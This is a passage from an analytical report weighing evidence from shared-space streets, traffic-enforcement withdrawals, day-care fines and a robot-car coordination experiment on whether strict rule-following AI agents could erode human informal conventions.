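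The official study behind the UK government's 2011 guidance was more favourable. Consultants recorded that every pedestrian in Elwick Square followed their "desire line", the route they would naturally take. But the consultants watched only 30 people, and they drew the lines after seeing where those people walked. A pedestrian who made a detour to avoid traffic could therefore be counted as following their desire line.

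Moody and Melia did not film the old ring road, measure speeds or observe a comparison street. The traffic had also become two-way and the speed limit had changed, so the removal of kerbs and signals may not explain everything they saw. The authorities knew of six accidents with four casualties between November 2008 and January 2011, which supporters cited as an improvement. But some interviewees knew people who avoided the square altogether, and a street's accident count can fall because nervous pedestrians no longer use it.

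Exhibition Road, which runs past the museums of South Kensington in London, was a conventional dual carriageway until the borough rebuilt it with a single surface. The work finished in 2012 and cost over £27 million, according to Imperial Consultants' *Exhibition Road Showcase*. Video from before and after shows that more cyclists, especially commuters, used the new street, and that they rode more slowly in the part used mostly by pedestrians.

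Drivers do not seem to have stayed slow. The borough's figures, reported in Road Safety GB's *Are shared space schemes increasing vehicle speeds?* (2019), show the average speed rising from 22 mph in 2013 to 27 mph six years later. Edquist and Corben had warned that drivers might slow down only while a street is new to them, just as people who know a railway crossing well are less likely to look for trains. The London figures fit that warning, but they include no speed from before 2013 and no comparison street, and average speeds also rise when traffic thins out. At the Laweiplein, by contrast, accidents fell from ten in the first full year after rebuilding to three in the next and one in the year after that. People there may have needed time to learn the new layout.

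Bristol came closest to removing only a rule. In March 2010 the city switched off the traffic lights at two sites with about 600 vehicles an hour and left the streets otherwise unchanged. Most pedestrians said the lights were safer and easier to use. This suggests that they preferred not to negotiate with drivers, but it doesn't show that they were bad at it.

The safety record across sites is inconclusive. Edquist and Corben gathered crash data from 18 streets that used shared-space principles to some degree, mostly in Britain and the Netherlands, and found crash rates neither consistently higher nor lower than on comparable conventional streets. Many of the evaluations lacked a comparison site, covered too short a time or did not count how many people used the street. Few recorded collisions between cyclists and pedestrians, a serious gap because the design puts the two groups together.

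### People who cannot negotiate by sight

Blind pedestrians cannot make eye contact with drivers or see a car slow down, and many find their way by following the kerb, which a level surface removes. Deaf pedestrians may not hear a bicycle coming up behind them, and people who walk slowly have less time to step aside. In *Shared Space: Safe or Dangerous?*, Methorst and colleagues (2007) accepted that the schemes improved the look and feel of streets but concluded that "the toll is paid by pedestrians and bicyclists".

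In 2015 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a blind former Paralympic swimmer who campaigns against shared space, published a survey in which 63 per cent of respondents reported a bad experience of it and 35 per cent said they avoided it. People with a complaint are more likely to answer a campaigner's survey, so these percentages probably overstate how common such experiences are among the general public, but they do show that some people lost the use of a street. Wheelchair users in the survey said it was virtually impossible to find a safe place to cross. But Gerlach and colleagues had seen many wheelchair users in Drachten and Haren who seemed to benefit from the level surface, so the effect on wheelchair users may depend on the speed and volume of traffic.

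Designers had several replies. Monderman thought that most objections came from poor communication and that planners should consult every group early. In *Shared Space: Reconciling People, Places and Traffic* (2008), Ben Hamilton-Baillie, the British designer who did most to promote the idea, drew on research by Allan Jacobs. Jacobs held that separating cars from pedestrians makes both less safe, because drivers pay more attention when people are around them. That argument depends on drivers noticing pedestrians, and it is little help to a pedestrian who cannot tell whether a driver has noticed them.

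The Shared Space project took the loss of kerbs and formal crossings more seriously. It called for new cues to guide blind people without separating pedestrians and vehicles again. In Drachten the authorities later added raised guidance strips at De Drift, but Gerlach and colleagues point out that these didn't connect to anything, because the surrounding streets had none. Auckland went further by keeping a strip along the buildings free of vehicles and obstacles. Edquist and Corben also recommend this kind of protected space, which in practice means restoring part of the pavement and one firm rule about who may use it.

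In July 2018 the UK's Department for Transport asked councils to pause new shared-space schemes. Nusrat Ghani, then a transport minister, said the schemes "just don't work" for blind and partially sighted people. The department also withdrew its 2011 guidance. It later explained that the pause applied to level-surface schemes in busy places such as town centres, so schemes in quiet residential streets could still go ahead. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation had already suggested dropping the term "shared space" and distinguishing streets that give pedestrians priority from those that only have fewer signs and markings.

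### Why speed and traffic matter

Pedestrians depend on drivers giving way much more often on busy streets than on quiet ones. Suppose a pedestrian needs six seconds to cross and vehicles arrive at random. With 100 vehicles an hour, the pedestrian can cross at once, without anybody slowing down, about 85 per cent of the time. This falls to 51 per cent with 400 vehicles an hour and to 24 per cent with 850, the flow in Elwick Square at busy times. At that flow, three pedestrians in four must wait or persuade a driver to stop, and a driver who stops holds up a queue.

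TRL's observations suggest that people stop sharing the street at even lower traffic volumes. Adults mingled with traffic at up to about 90 vehicles an hour, but at 110 they used the street as if it had a carriageway and pavements. German design rules issued in 2006 recommend mixing traffic only up to 400 vehicles an hour and 30 km/h. The consultants who studied ten British sites found that drivers gave way less often where there were more vehicles and more often where there were more pedestrians.

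The faster a car is going, the earlier its driver has to decide whether to yield to a pedestrian. With one second to react and firm braking, a car stops in about 13 metres from 30 km/h and about 28 metres from 50 km/h. The faster driver therefore has to decide when the pedestrian is about twice as far away and their intentions are harder to judge. On Widemarsh Street in Hereford, where vehicles were few and already slow, older people and people with impaired sight found it easier to share the street.

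Shared-space schemes can work even with heavy traffic. Poynton in Cheshire rebuilt a signalled crossroads that carries 26,000 vehicles a day, and average speeds fell to about 20 mph while journey times and pedestrians' waits became shorter. Across the ten British sites, traffic was also slower where designers had removed more of the markings and kerbs. Moody and Melia warn against treating this as cause and effect, because engineers may have been willing to remove more where traffic was already slow.

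### Self-driving vehicles where there are few rules

Shared space is awkward for an AI agent that follows rules rigidly, because few written rules apply there. The agent is left mostly with the duty not to hit anybody, so its behavior depends on how cautious it is. Millard-Ball's model of pedestrians and self-driving cars predicts that people will walk in front of such a car whenever they like.

Trials of driverless shuttles in European towns give that prediction some support. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, pedestrians in the CityMobil2 project thought they had priority over the shuttles where there were no road markings. Pedestrians and cyclists near the Dutch WePods felt safer around them than around ordinary vehicles because the shuttles were slow. But residents of Sion in Switzerland said they kept away from the shuttles there, and people in another trial expected the shuttle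 to behave like a vehicle with a driver. These are mostly reports of what people thought, and people who claim priority in an interview may still give way on the street.

In their own study, Wang and colleagues recorded how pedestrians behaved around a small electric car that was fitted for automation but had a human driver. The car made 52 trips around the University of Sydney between March 2018 and April 2019, passing through two shared pedestrian areas and a car park at about walking pace. The driver avoided using the horn or gesturing, and stopped only when someone blocked the way. In about 5.6 hours of video from these places, the researchers counted 304 occasions when pedestrians reacted to the car.

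Pedestrians did most of the adjusting. They changed course on 108 of those occasions, and people standing nearby moved aside on another 40. Once, six people playing with a ball stopped when one of them noticed the car and waved it through. On another trip, a wheelchair user and two helpers blocked a narrow entrance without realising it, and the car waited two and a half minutes until a passer-by asked them to move. Most drivers would have asked much sooner. A vehicle that never prompts people to move depends on other people's judgment.

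People could see the car's driver, and the researchers counted only people who reacted, so the study does not show that people yield more to machines. It also did not test whether the politeness would last. Curiosity was the most common response, with people staring at the car 128 times, and a vehicle that came past every ten minutes would presumably attract less goodwill.

In a virtual-reality study of a shared self-driving vehicle in a pedestrian area, some participants said the vehicle could have gone faster. *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) identifies the unsolved problem of discouraging pedestrians from repeatedly making such a vehicle stop. It also suggests that these areas may need signs, road markings and fixed stopping points. Designers would then be bringing rules back to places that had done without them, because the vehicle cannot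 negotiate effectively with pedestrians over who goes first.

### Whether the skill had gone

Monderman's schemes fit poorly with his own claim that people were losing the capacity to behave responsibly. If drivers had lost it, removing the signs should have caused chaos, at least at first. Instead, Drachten had no serious injuries at either junction after the rebuilding, and in Ashford pedestrians and drivers worked out who went first without a rule. Strict rules may have stopped people from negotiating at those junctions, but they evidently still knew how, because they did so soon after the rules had gone.

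Drivers had probably kept in practice at negotiating priority elsewhere. The Shared Space project lists car parks, campsites, market squares and narrow country lanes as places where people have always sorted out priority informally. A driver who obeyed the lights at the Laweiplein every morning may have negotiated for a parking space ten minutes later. The schemes therefore cannot show what would happen to people who dealt with strict rule-followers everywhere. Robotaxis would create that situation only if they filled the car parks and lanes as well as the main roads. An insurer could create it more easily by giving every claim to the same strict AI agent, so that its staff never had to weigh an exception.

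De Drift suggests that a particular convention is easier to lose than the general ability to form one. When the signs were removed, drivers there could have adopted a new order, but they kept the old one because each expected the others to. If strict robotaxis ended the Pittsburgh left, the city's drivers would still know how to let someone turn with a wave of the hand, but they would no longer expect one another to offer at traffic lights.

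## What happens when enforcement is tightened or withdrawn

When engineers removed the priority signs at De Drift, many drivers kept following the order the signs had set. Changes in enforcement allow a closer test of the lasting effects of strictness, because the written rule stays the same and only the penalty is added or removed. A city may fine speeding drivers for years until a new law, a referendum or a budget cut ends the fines. How people then drive shows whether strict enforcement improved their driving, worsened it or had no lasting effect.

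### Three predictions

Suppose half the drivers passing a school break the speed limit. The city puts up a camera, the share falls to 30 per cent, and later the city takes the camera down. If drivers slowed only because the fine deterred them, the share should return to 50 per cent. If slowing down has become a habit, the share should stay below 50 per cent, perhaps at 40. But it could rise to 60 per cent if the fine displaced some drivers' own reasons for slowing near children. Economists call this crowding out, the weakening of a moral or social motive when someone introduces a penalty or formal control.

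Only crowding out supports the worry about strict AI agents. In the before, during and after test, a return to the original 50 per cent after the camera is removed means that drivers had merely adapted to it.

Speeding could return to 50 per cent despite some crowding out, if a few drivers kept the habit of slowing down and this offset others' lost reluctance to speed. More often, the researcher doesn't know how common speeding was before enforcement began. If they know only that it rose from 30 per cent after the camera came down, they can say that habit did not keep it at 30 per cent, but not whether it returned to its original level or rose above it. Several of the most careful studies have this gap because their credibility comes from how enforcement was withdrawn, and nobody ran an equally credible experiment when it began.

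### Oregon's troopers

Authorities tend to send more police where the roads are dangerous, so comparing places with many and few officers is a poor way to measure what the officers achieve. *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (DeAngelo and Hansen, 2014) avoids this problem by studying a mass layoff in February 2003, when the Oregon State Police dismissed 35 per cent of its roadway troopers solely because of budget cuts. Citations fell sharply, and road injuries and deaths rose significantly. The estimates were similar whether the researchers chose their comparison group by geography or by a data-driven method.

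The estimate is valid only if, without the layoff, road safety in Oregon would have followed the same trend as in the comparison group. That is plausible because the state did not cut the troopers in response to anything drivers had done. The result is evidence that years of patrols had not given Oregonians a strong habit of driving safely without them. But Oregon had no earlier period without patrols for comparison, so the result is consistent with both deterrence and crowding out. Troopers also take drunk drivers off the road, so some of the extra deaths may have come from a few dangerous drivers who would otherwise have been stopped, while everyone else drove as before.

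Many American police forces have made fewer traffic stops since 2020, which looks like a larger version of the same experiment. In Portland, Oregon, 63 people died on the roads in 2021, the most in three decades, and Willamette Week's *As traffic crashes and deaths continue to soar* (2022) named the lack of enforcement as a contributor. However, the Portland figures add little to the evidence from 2003, because the pandemic changed how much and when people drove in those same years, and the figures include no similar city that kept up its stops.

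### Red-light cameras in Houston and Virginia

Houston began installing red-light cameras in 2006 and had them at 66 intersections by November 2010. That month, voters narrowly banned them against the wishes of the police and the mayor's office, and the city switched them off at once. Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, used 12 years of police crash records to study the effects.

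Cities usually put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent. After an unusually bad year, crashes at such places tend to fall with or without a camera, which makes cameras look more effective than they are. The referendum helped avoid this problem because it ended enforcement at every camera intersection on the same day, regardless of crash record. Gallagher and Fisher compared these intersections with Houston intersections that had similar crash histories but no cameras, and with camera intersections in Dallas, which the vote did not affect.

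*You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another crossing its path, rose by 26 per cent after the cameras were turned off. All other crashes fell by 18 per cent, or 19 per cent in the published version. Angle crashes are about a third of the total at a typical intersection. For every 100 crashes with the cameras on, there would therefore be about 97 with them off, as angle crashes rose from 33 to 42 and others fell from 67 to 55. The researchers' estimate for the total was a fall of 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from no change.

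Drivers were trading one risk for another. A driver close to the junction when the light turns amber can go on and risk hitting crossing traffic, or brake hard and risk being hit from behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting through is worth 1 to the driver, and that the average crash loss is 2 for going on and 3 for braking hard. Going on then has a net loss of 1 and braking a loss of 3, so the driver goes on. A camera that adds a fine of 4 raises the net loss from going on to 5, so the driver brakes, even though braking is more dangerous.

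This is the closest any enforcement study comes to measuring judgment. While the cameras were on, some drivers stopped at the signal when a competent driver would have continued, and they were hit from behind. Rear-end crashes declined after the cameras were turned off, so drivers seem to have gone back to judging the traffic rather than the risk of a ticket. Strict enforcement apparently distorted their judgment but did not destroy it. The estimates cannot rule out a smaller lasting loss, because they compare the intersections with and without working cameras, not with their state before 2006.

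Streetsblog NYC's *Crashes Doubled After Houston Banned Red Light Cameras* (2015) based its headline on police figures, without a comparison group. If total crashes rose no more at the camera intersections than at similar ones without cameras, the ban cannot explain a doubling. That comparison may be flawed because drivers could have taken other routes to avoid the cameras. Gallagher and Fisher found signs of slightly more traffic at intersections without cameras, but a comparison with Dallas, which Houston drivers' route changes could not affect, confirmed their main results.

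Crash counts are only indirect evidence of how people drive. *Turning off the cameras* (Porter, Johnson and Bland, 2013) reports more than 2,700 direct observations from Virginia, where the law permitting red-light cameras expired in 2005. Observers watched former camera sites, other junctions in the same city and junctions in a different city before the law expired, just afterwards and a year later. Red-light running at the former camera sites nearly tripled at once and had more than quadrupled a year later, when it matched the rate at the junctions that had never had cameras.

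Gallagher and Fisher describe that quadrupling as a return to roughly the rate before the cameras. Martinez and Porter had earlier found that the same city's cameras cut red-light running by 67 per cent in their first eight months. A fall of that size leaves a third of the violations, so quadrupling would put them a third above the original rate, which might suggest crowding out. But the cameras may have cut violations further after those eight months, and drivers at the former camera sites ended up no worse than drivers elsewhere. Deterrence is the simplest explanation, and any habit that formed did not last a year.

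### Speed cameras in Ontario

Toronto has withdrawn speed cameras on a larger scale, first from individual streets and then from the whole city at once. The program began in January 2020 with 50 mobile cameras, nearly all near schools. The city moved them to new sites after three to six months, so researchers could measure speeds at each site before, during and after a camera's stay.

The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023) reports that the share of drivers over the limit in 40 km/h zones fell from 51.7 per cent before enforcement to 29.2 per cent during it. After adjusting for road type and location, the researchers put the overall reduction at 45 per cent. Speeding fell most among the fastest drivers, with 87 per cent fewer vehicles travelling more than 20 km/h over the limit, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Cameras cut speeding by 45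 per cent in Toronto school zones* (2025). Speeding returned to its previous level after the cameras were moved.

The pandemic disrupted the first part of the study, but the cameras came and went on different dates at different sites, so a general change in traffic could hardly have produced the same fall and rise at all of them. The result fits deterrence well. Drivers had at most six months to form a habit, so the study cannot show what effect several years of enforcement would have after it ended.

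Ontario's government then unintentionally created a longer test when it called the cameras a "cash grab" and banned municipalities from using them to issue tickets from 14 November 2025. In Brampton, next to Toronto, the cameras stopped ticketing but kept recording speeds. They registered 31,581 speeding incidents in the last week of enforcement and 71,258 in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to figures from a city councillor reported by CP24 (2025). The same cameras made both counts, so a change of equipment cannot explain the difference. Drivers had learned from the news or public debate that the cameras no longer led to tickets, and within days more of them were speeding past.

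Ottawa had enforced the limit at some sites for four years, and compliance there had risen from 16 to 87 per cent. Global News reported, citing the city's preliminary data, that speeding was up again five months after the ban. Drivers may well have formed a habit over four years of improvement, but the reported figures do not include how far compliance fell.

The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compares speeds at 104 former camera sites during enforcement and in the months after it. The share of vehicles at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0 to 8.1 per cent. The speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay under rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. Operating speeds increased at 101 of the 104 sites, according to CP24 (2026). The city used short roadside surveys for the later measurements, but where it could run them alongside the earlier method, the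 results differed by less than 1 km/h.

The city's comparison has no starting level and no group of untreated streets, though the earlier evaluation offers a rough substitute for the starting level. The table shows the percentage of vehicles over the limit by any amount.

| Speed limit | Before cameras, earlier study | During cameras, earlier study | During cameras, 2026 report | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
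| 30 km/h | 59.8 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 71.1 |
| 40 km/h | 51.7 | 29.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 |
| 50 km/h (50 or more in the 2026 report) | 58.4 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 41.5 |

Speeding after the ban was well below the level in the earlier study on the faster streets, but higher on the slowest. The first result could reflect a habit drivers had partly kept, and the second could reflect crowding out, but neither inference is safe because the two reports cover different sets of sites and only 13 of the 104 sites have a 30 km/h limit. At most, the figures are consistent with a partial habit remaining after long enforcement.

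The data on deaths are not yet conclusive. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of the previous four years. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera. City staff think the cameras probably also slowed drivers on streets that never had one, and that speeds may have risen there too since the ban, but they have no data on this possible spillover.

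### Diplomats who could park anywhere

The reverse case comes from New York, where until 2002 immunity protected United Nations diplomats from punishment for ignoring parking fines. They accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets between November 1997 and the end of 2002. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used those tickets to measure how people behave when only their own norms restrain them.

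The norms varied widely between countries. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid parking tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while Norway's and Sweden's had none. Diplomats from countries that score badly on surveys of corruption had significantly more unpaid tickets. All the diplomats worked in the same city at similar jobs, and 87 per cent of the missions were within a mile of the UN complex, so differences in local policing or parking are unlikely to explain the pattern. The pattern also held for tickets issued late at night and far from the UN.

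In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York City to take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city used this power against 30 countries that month. Unpaid violations then fell by about 98 per cent. Some diplomats may have started paying their tickets instead of parking legally, but the estimated drop is still around 97 per cent when paid tickets are counted too. The policy applied to all diplomats, so there was no comparison group, and the only evidence that enforcement caused the drop is its size and timing.

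While immunity lasted, diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York. Fisman and Miguel put the increase at 8.4 per cent for each additional month, but their equation uses the logarithm of months, which implies a much slower rise of about 6 per cent for each doubling of a diplomat's stay. The proportional rise was steepest for diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level and perhaps learned that they would not be punished.

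This norm was lost where enforcement was absent. Evidence for the worry that strict AI agents erode norms would have to show a norm weakening under strict enforcement and staying weak afterwards. The city kept its new power to take diplomats' plates through the end of the data in 2005, so the data cannot show whether that threat had weakened the Norwegians' conscience.

### The day-care fine in Haifa

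The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. They closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract did not mention any consequence for lateness. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 experiment at these centres. After the researchers had counted late parents for four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

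The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Centres were assigned at random, so another event is unlikely to have caused this, and the two groups did not differ significantly at the start. The groups were small, but late arrivals rose by at least five a week in all six fined centres. They rose in only one of the four centres without a fine, by less than one a week. The average fined centre had about 34 children, and so about 170 collections a week. The share of collections that were late rose from roughly 5 per cent to 11 per cent, so most parents remained punctual throughout.

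According to the crowding-out explanation, parents had seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they should not take advantage. The fine turned the extra time into a service with a price, and a low one, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents who paid no longer felt guilty about being late. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after week 16, when the fine had been removed and gratitude should have returned. Gneezy and Rustichini account for that period with a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", but this mostly restates the finding.

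The rival reading is that parents responded to what they learned about the manager, without any change in conscience. Before the fine, they did not know what the centre would do to persistent latecomers, and it might have expelled their child. They inferred from the small fine that the manager was mild and would do nothing worse than charge them 10 shekels. Over two or three weeks they tested this by coming late more often, and nothing worse happened. Cancelling the fine did not make the manager look any stricter, so they had no reason to change back. Gneezy and Rustichini modelled this as a game in which the manager is either mild or severe, which predicts all three phases without an extra assumption. They concluded that their data could not refute either reading.

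They also mention an explanation that has attracted less attention and is closer to the concern about conventions. One more late parent hardly matters to a teacher who is already waiting for someone else's child, so each parent has less reason to be punctual when many others are late. A temporary fine could push a centre from a pattern of punctuality into one of lateness, which would then sustain itself. On this account, parents may be as considerate as ever and still come late more often, because they expect others to be late.

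### Other fines, other results

A similar fine had the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a small city outside Paris, which began charging late parents at its 32 municipal centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction* ("The construction of a sanction"), report that late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The city had consulted parents first, and it explained that it was charging them because lateness caused trouble for the staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort.

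Both readings of Haifa are consistent with this. An appeal on behalf of the staff might have protected the parents' sense of obligation, while parents learned from the threat of exclusion that the city was not mild. Asnières had no comparison group, and parents were late for only 0.6 per cent of collections to begin with. The fine also stayed in force, so nobody has seen what parents would do if it were removed. Deschamps and Pénin point out that punctuality had depended partly on each parent's belief that the others were punctual, which makes the norm fragile even without a fine.

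Online survey experiments have not reproduced the Haifa pattern either. Respondents who read about a day-care fine said they would be late less often, and their answers returned to their original level when the fine ended. But respondents did not have to face a tired teacher, and they may have predicted poorly how a fine would change their feelings about being late.

The best support for crowding out comes from a laboratory experiment with real work. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance for a task. Those who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group had to pay the partner a small fine for this, another a fine in proportion to the extra work, and a third nothing. The three groups performed equally well on average, but fines made selfish people more reliable and considerate people less so.

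In a further version, the fine went to the experimenters instead of the partner, so nobody could see it as payment for the partner's time. Considerate people became more reliable than they had been without a fine. A fine can therefore weaken or strengthen a motive, depending on whether it looks like a purchase. In Haifa, the money went to the centre's owner and the waiting teacher got nothing extra, but parents may well have thought they were buying time from the centre.

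Bigger fines for offences against strangers generally reduce those offences, as deterrence theory predicts. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) reports that red-light running fell sharply when the fine rose, including in Israel. The fine there in 1998 was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the day-care fine. Drivers are unlikely to see that as a fair price for running a red light, or to have felt that anyone was doing them a favour.

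### The cases side by side

The comparison below uses "before" for the period without the enforcement in question, even where a study's own baseline was a period with it.

| Case | Before | During | After | Comparison group | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon troopers, DeAngelo and Hansen | No period without patrols | Fewer deaths and injuries | More deaths and injuries, with 35% fewer troopers | Yes | Deterrence or crowding out |
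| Houston cameras, Gallagher and Fisher | No estimate for a return to this level | More rear-end and other crashes, fewer angle crashes | Angle crashes up 26%, others down 18% | Yes | Deterrence, though an overshoot is possible |
| Virginia cameras, Porter and colleagues | Rate similar to that a year after removal | Running of red lights down 67% in the first eight months | Same rate as at junctions without cameras | Yes | Deterrence |
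| Toronto school cameras, Toronto Metropolitan University | Normal speeding | Speeding down 45% | Back to previous level | Sites with different dates | Deterrence |
| Toronto after the ban, City of Toronto | Not measured at the same sites | 2.0% at least 11 km/h over | 8.1% | No | Any of the three, but not a full habit |
| Diplomats' parking, Fisman and Miguel | 0.90 unpaid tickets a month each | 0.02 | Enforcement continued | No | Deterrence while it lasts |
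| Haifa fine, Gneezy and Rustichini | 8.0 late a week | 16.4 | 18.7 | Yes, random | Crowding out, or news of a mild sanction |
| Asnières fine, Deschamps and Pénin | 159 late a month | 96 | Fine continued | No | Deterrence or a stronger norm |

Virginia and the first Toronto study are the only traffic cases that measured all three periods well enough to separate the predictions, and in both, people returned to roughly where they had started. Haifa is the only case where conduct ended up worse than it began. Among the cases where enforcement ended, it is also the only one where the conduct depended on consideration between people who met regularly, and that difference may matter more than the number of cases on each side. Most of the informal conventions that strict AI agents might damage also depend on consideration, though on the road it is usually between strangers.

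### When nobody is punished

Troopers, cameras and day-care managers enforced rules with fines. A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit does not fine the driver behind it. It sets an example and, on a narrow street, also gets in the way. This difference removes much of the reason to expect crowding out. Considerate people in the laboratory became less reliable when they could pay their partner for the trouble, but a driver stuck behind a robotaxi has no such payment to make. The robotaxi also doesn't show drivers that a punishment they feared is mild, which was the other explanation for the Haifa result.

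Some AI agents do punish, however. If a day-care centre lets an AI agent bill every late parent automatically, the agent is enforcing a fine and the Haifa result applies directly. A human manager might waive the charge for a parent whose train broke down, which would remind everyone that lateness should be exceptional. An agent that charges everyone the same amount without comment makes the fine look more like a price. A claims agent that rejects late forms is an intermediate case, because the claimant loses money but does not pay for permission to be late.

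The best-supported prediction is that behavior returns to its starting level when enforcement ends. Deterrence in the strict sense requires a penalty, but this return can happen even where there was none, provided people respond to current conditions. Someone who drives at 30 because the robotaxi ahead is doing 30 can speed up when it turns off. A strict example probably has little influence once it stops constraining people. In Brampton, speeding doubled within a week of enforcement ending, even though the cameras kept monitoring the same streets.

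Road safety improves if drivers make a habit of obeying the speed limit near a school and keep to it after the camera is removed. But a similar habit at the Pittsburgh light would help end the custom there, if drivers who began waiting as the rule requires because of robotaxis kept waiting after the robotaxis left. The weak signs of habit in Virginia and Toronto are therefore reassuring about customs that bend a rule, though disappointing for road safety.

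The quick returns in these studies may overstate how fast a shared custom would recover. Enforcement studies mostly measure choices that a driver makes alone, whereas the Pittsburgh left requires two drivers to expect it of each other. In Haifa, where whether one parent came late plausibly depended on whether others did, lateness did not fall in the four weeks after the fine ended.

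## Whether machine assistance changes how people treat each other

Evidence from robotaxi recordings, speed cameras and fines shows how people respond to a machine or a penalty, but it rarely shows whether that response carries over into how they treat each other, as the third premise requires. Testing this requires observing how people treat each other while a machine is involved, and preferably after it is gone. A few laboratory experiments do this, and the most direct one used toy-sized cars.

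### Two cars on one road

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) put 300 Americans into pairs for ten rounds of a driving task. The two members of each pair drove small robot cars towards each other on the same model road, each using a web browser at home and watching through a camera on their car. Either driver could pull off the road to let the other through, but a car lost three-quarters of its speed while off the road. Drivers could earn up to $1.50 a round. They earned less for every second they took, and nothing if they crashed or took more than 30 seconds.

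Some pairs drove manually, with only a warning when the cars came close. Others had braking assistance, which stopped the car once at a fixed distance and left the driver to decide what to do next. A third group had steering assistance, which swerved at the last moment if the driver had not, and a fourth had both systems. Half the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Both drivers in a pair knew that they had the same equipment.

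A driver with a clear road earns *b*, swerving by hand costs *c*, and letting the car swerve costs *c\**. The table shows one driver's earnings if *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *c\** = 3.

| | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual car | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight, steering assistance | 7 | 10 |
| Swerve by hand | 6 | 6 |

In manual cars this is the chicken game, and two drivers who take turns swerving earn 10 and 6 alternately, an average of 8. The arrangement is also self-enforcing, because a driver who expects the other to go straight would earn 0 instead of 6 by refusing to swerve.

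Steering assistance removes that reason. Going straight now earns 7 instead of 6 if the other driver goes straight, and 10 instead of 6 if the other swerves, so it is the better choice either way. If both drivers reason this way, they earn 7 each, but they would average 8 by taking turns. To take turns, each would have to accept 6 instead of 7 whenever it was their turn to swerve, and trust the other to do the same next time.

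The altered game is not quite the Prisoner's Dilemma that Shirado and colleagues call it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would do better if both held back, but here two drivers who both swerve by hand earn only 6. Only taking turns earns more than driving straight, and only if *c\** is more than half of *c*. If an automatic swerve cost 1 instead of 3, two drivers going straight would earn 9 each and would have no reason to take turns.

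### What happened to turn-taking

The table gives the share of rounds in which one driver gave way as part of a pattern of taking turns.

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking assistance | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering assistance | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Each figure comes from 150 rounds played by 15 pairs, so the 24.7 per cent is 37 rounds, which as few as four pairs could have produced. The difference between 24.7 and 32.0 per cent may well be due to chance. The zeros are more convincing, because no pair took turns in any of the 300 rounds with steering assistance.

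Braking assistance, if anything, made drivers more considerate. Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 48.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 34.6 per cent in manual cars. The cars approached each other more slowly, which gave each driver time to see what the other intended. Steering assistance had the opposite effect. Drivers sped up, and they let the car swerve for them in 88 per cent of cases without messages and 71 per cent with them. When both drivers waited for their cars to steer, both cars left the road at the same time, leaving the middle of it unused. Messages could hardly help, because the cars had often passed each other before a message arrived.

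Shirado and colleagues set a larger penalty for swerving automatically than for swerving by hand, so pairs with both systems still faced the incentives of the chicken game, except that nobody crashed head-on. Suppose *c\** is 5. Two drivers who go straight then earn 5 each, and a driver who meets someone going straight does better to swerve and take 6. Drivers in these pairs often gave way, much as manual drivers did, but they rarely reciprocated, even when they could send messages. This suggests that payoffs alone don't explain the loss of turn-taking.

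Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers had stopped seeing the road as a shared problem. This is plausible, but pairs may also have had less reason to work anything out because the worst outcome was milder. Fewer messages cannot be the full explanation, because drivers with braking assistance took turns at least as often as manual drivers, even though they sent at least one message in only 28 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for manual drivers.

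The paper also scores how much drivers weighed the other person's progress against their own. It rated 13.6 per cent of manual driving as purely self-interested, compared with 79.3 per cent of driving with steering assistance. But the score gives no credit for an automatic swerve, on the ground that the driver did not intend a favour, so anyone who let the car steer looked selfish almost by definition. The score describes what drivers did for each other and is weak evidence that they had come to care less.

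### Richer, safer and less reciprocal

Drivers with steering assistance did better on the measures most people would check first. They crashed significantly less than manual drivers, though a car returning to the road could still hit the other from the side. They reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average, which was worth 12.5 cents a round. Among pairs with messages, assisted drivers earned 65.4 cents a round, compared with 55.8 cents for manual drivers. They earned more than even the manual pairs who took turns successfully.

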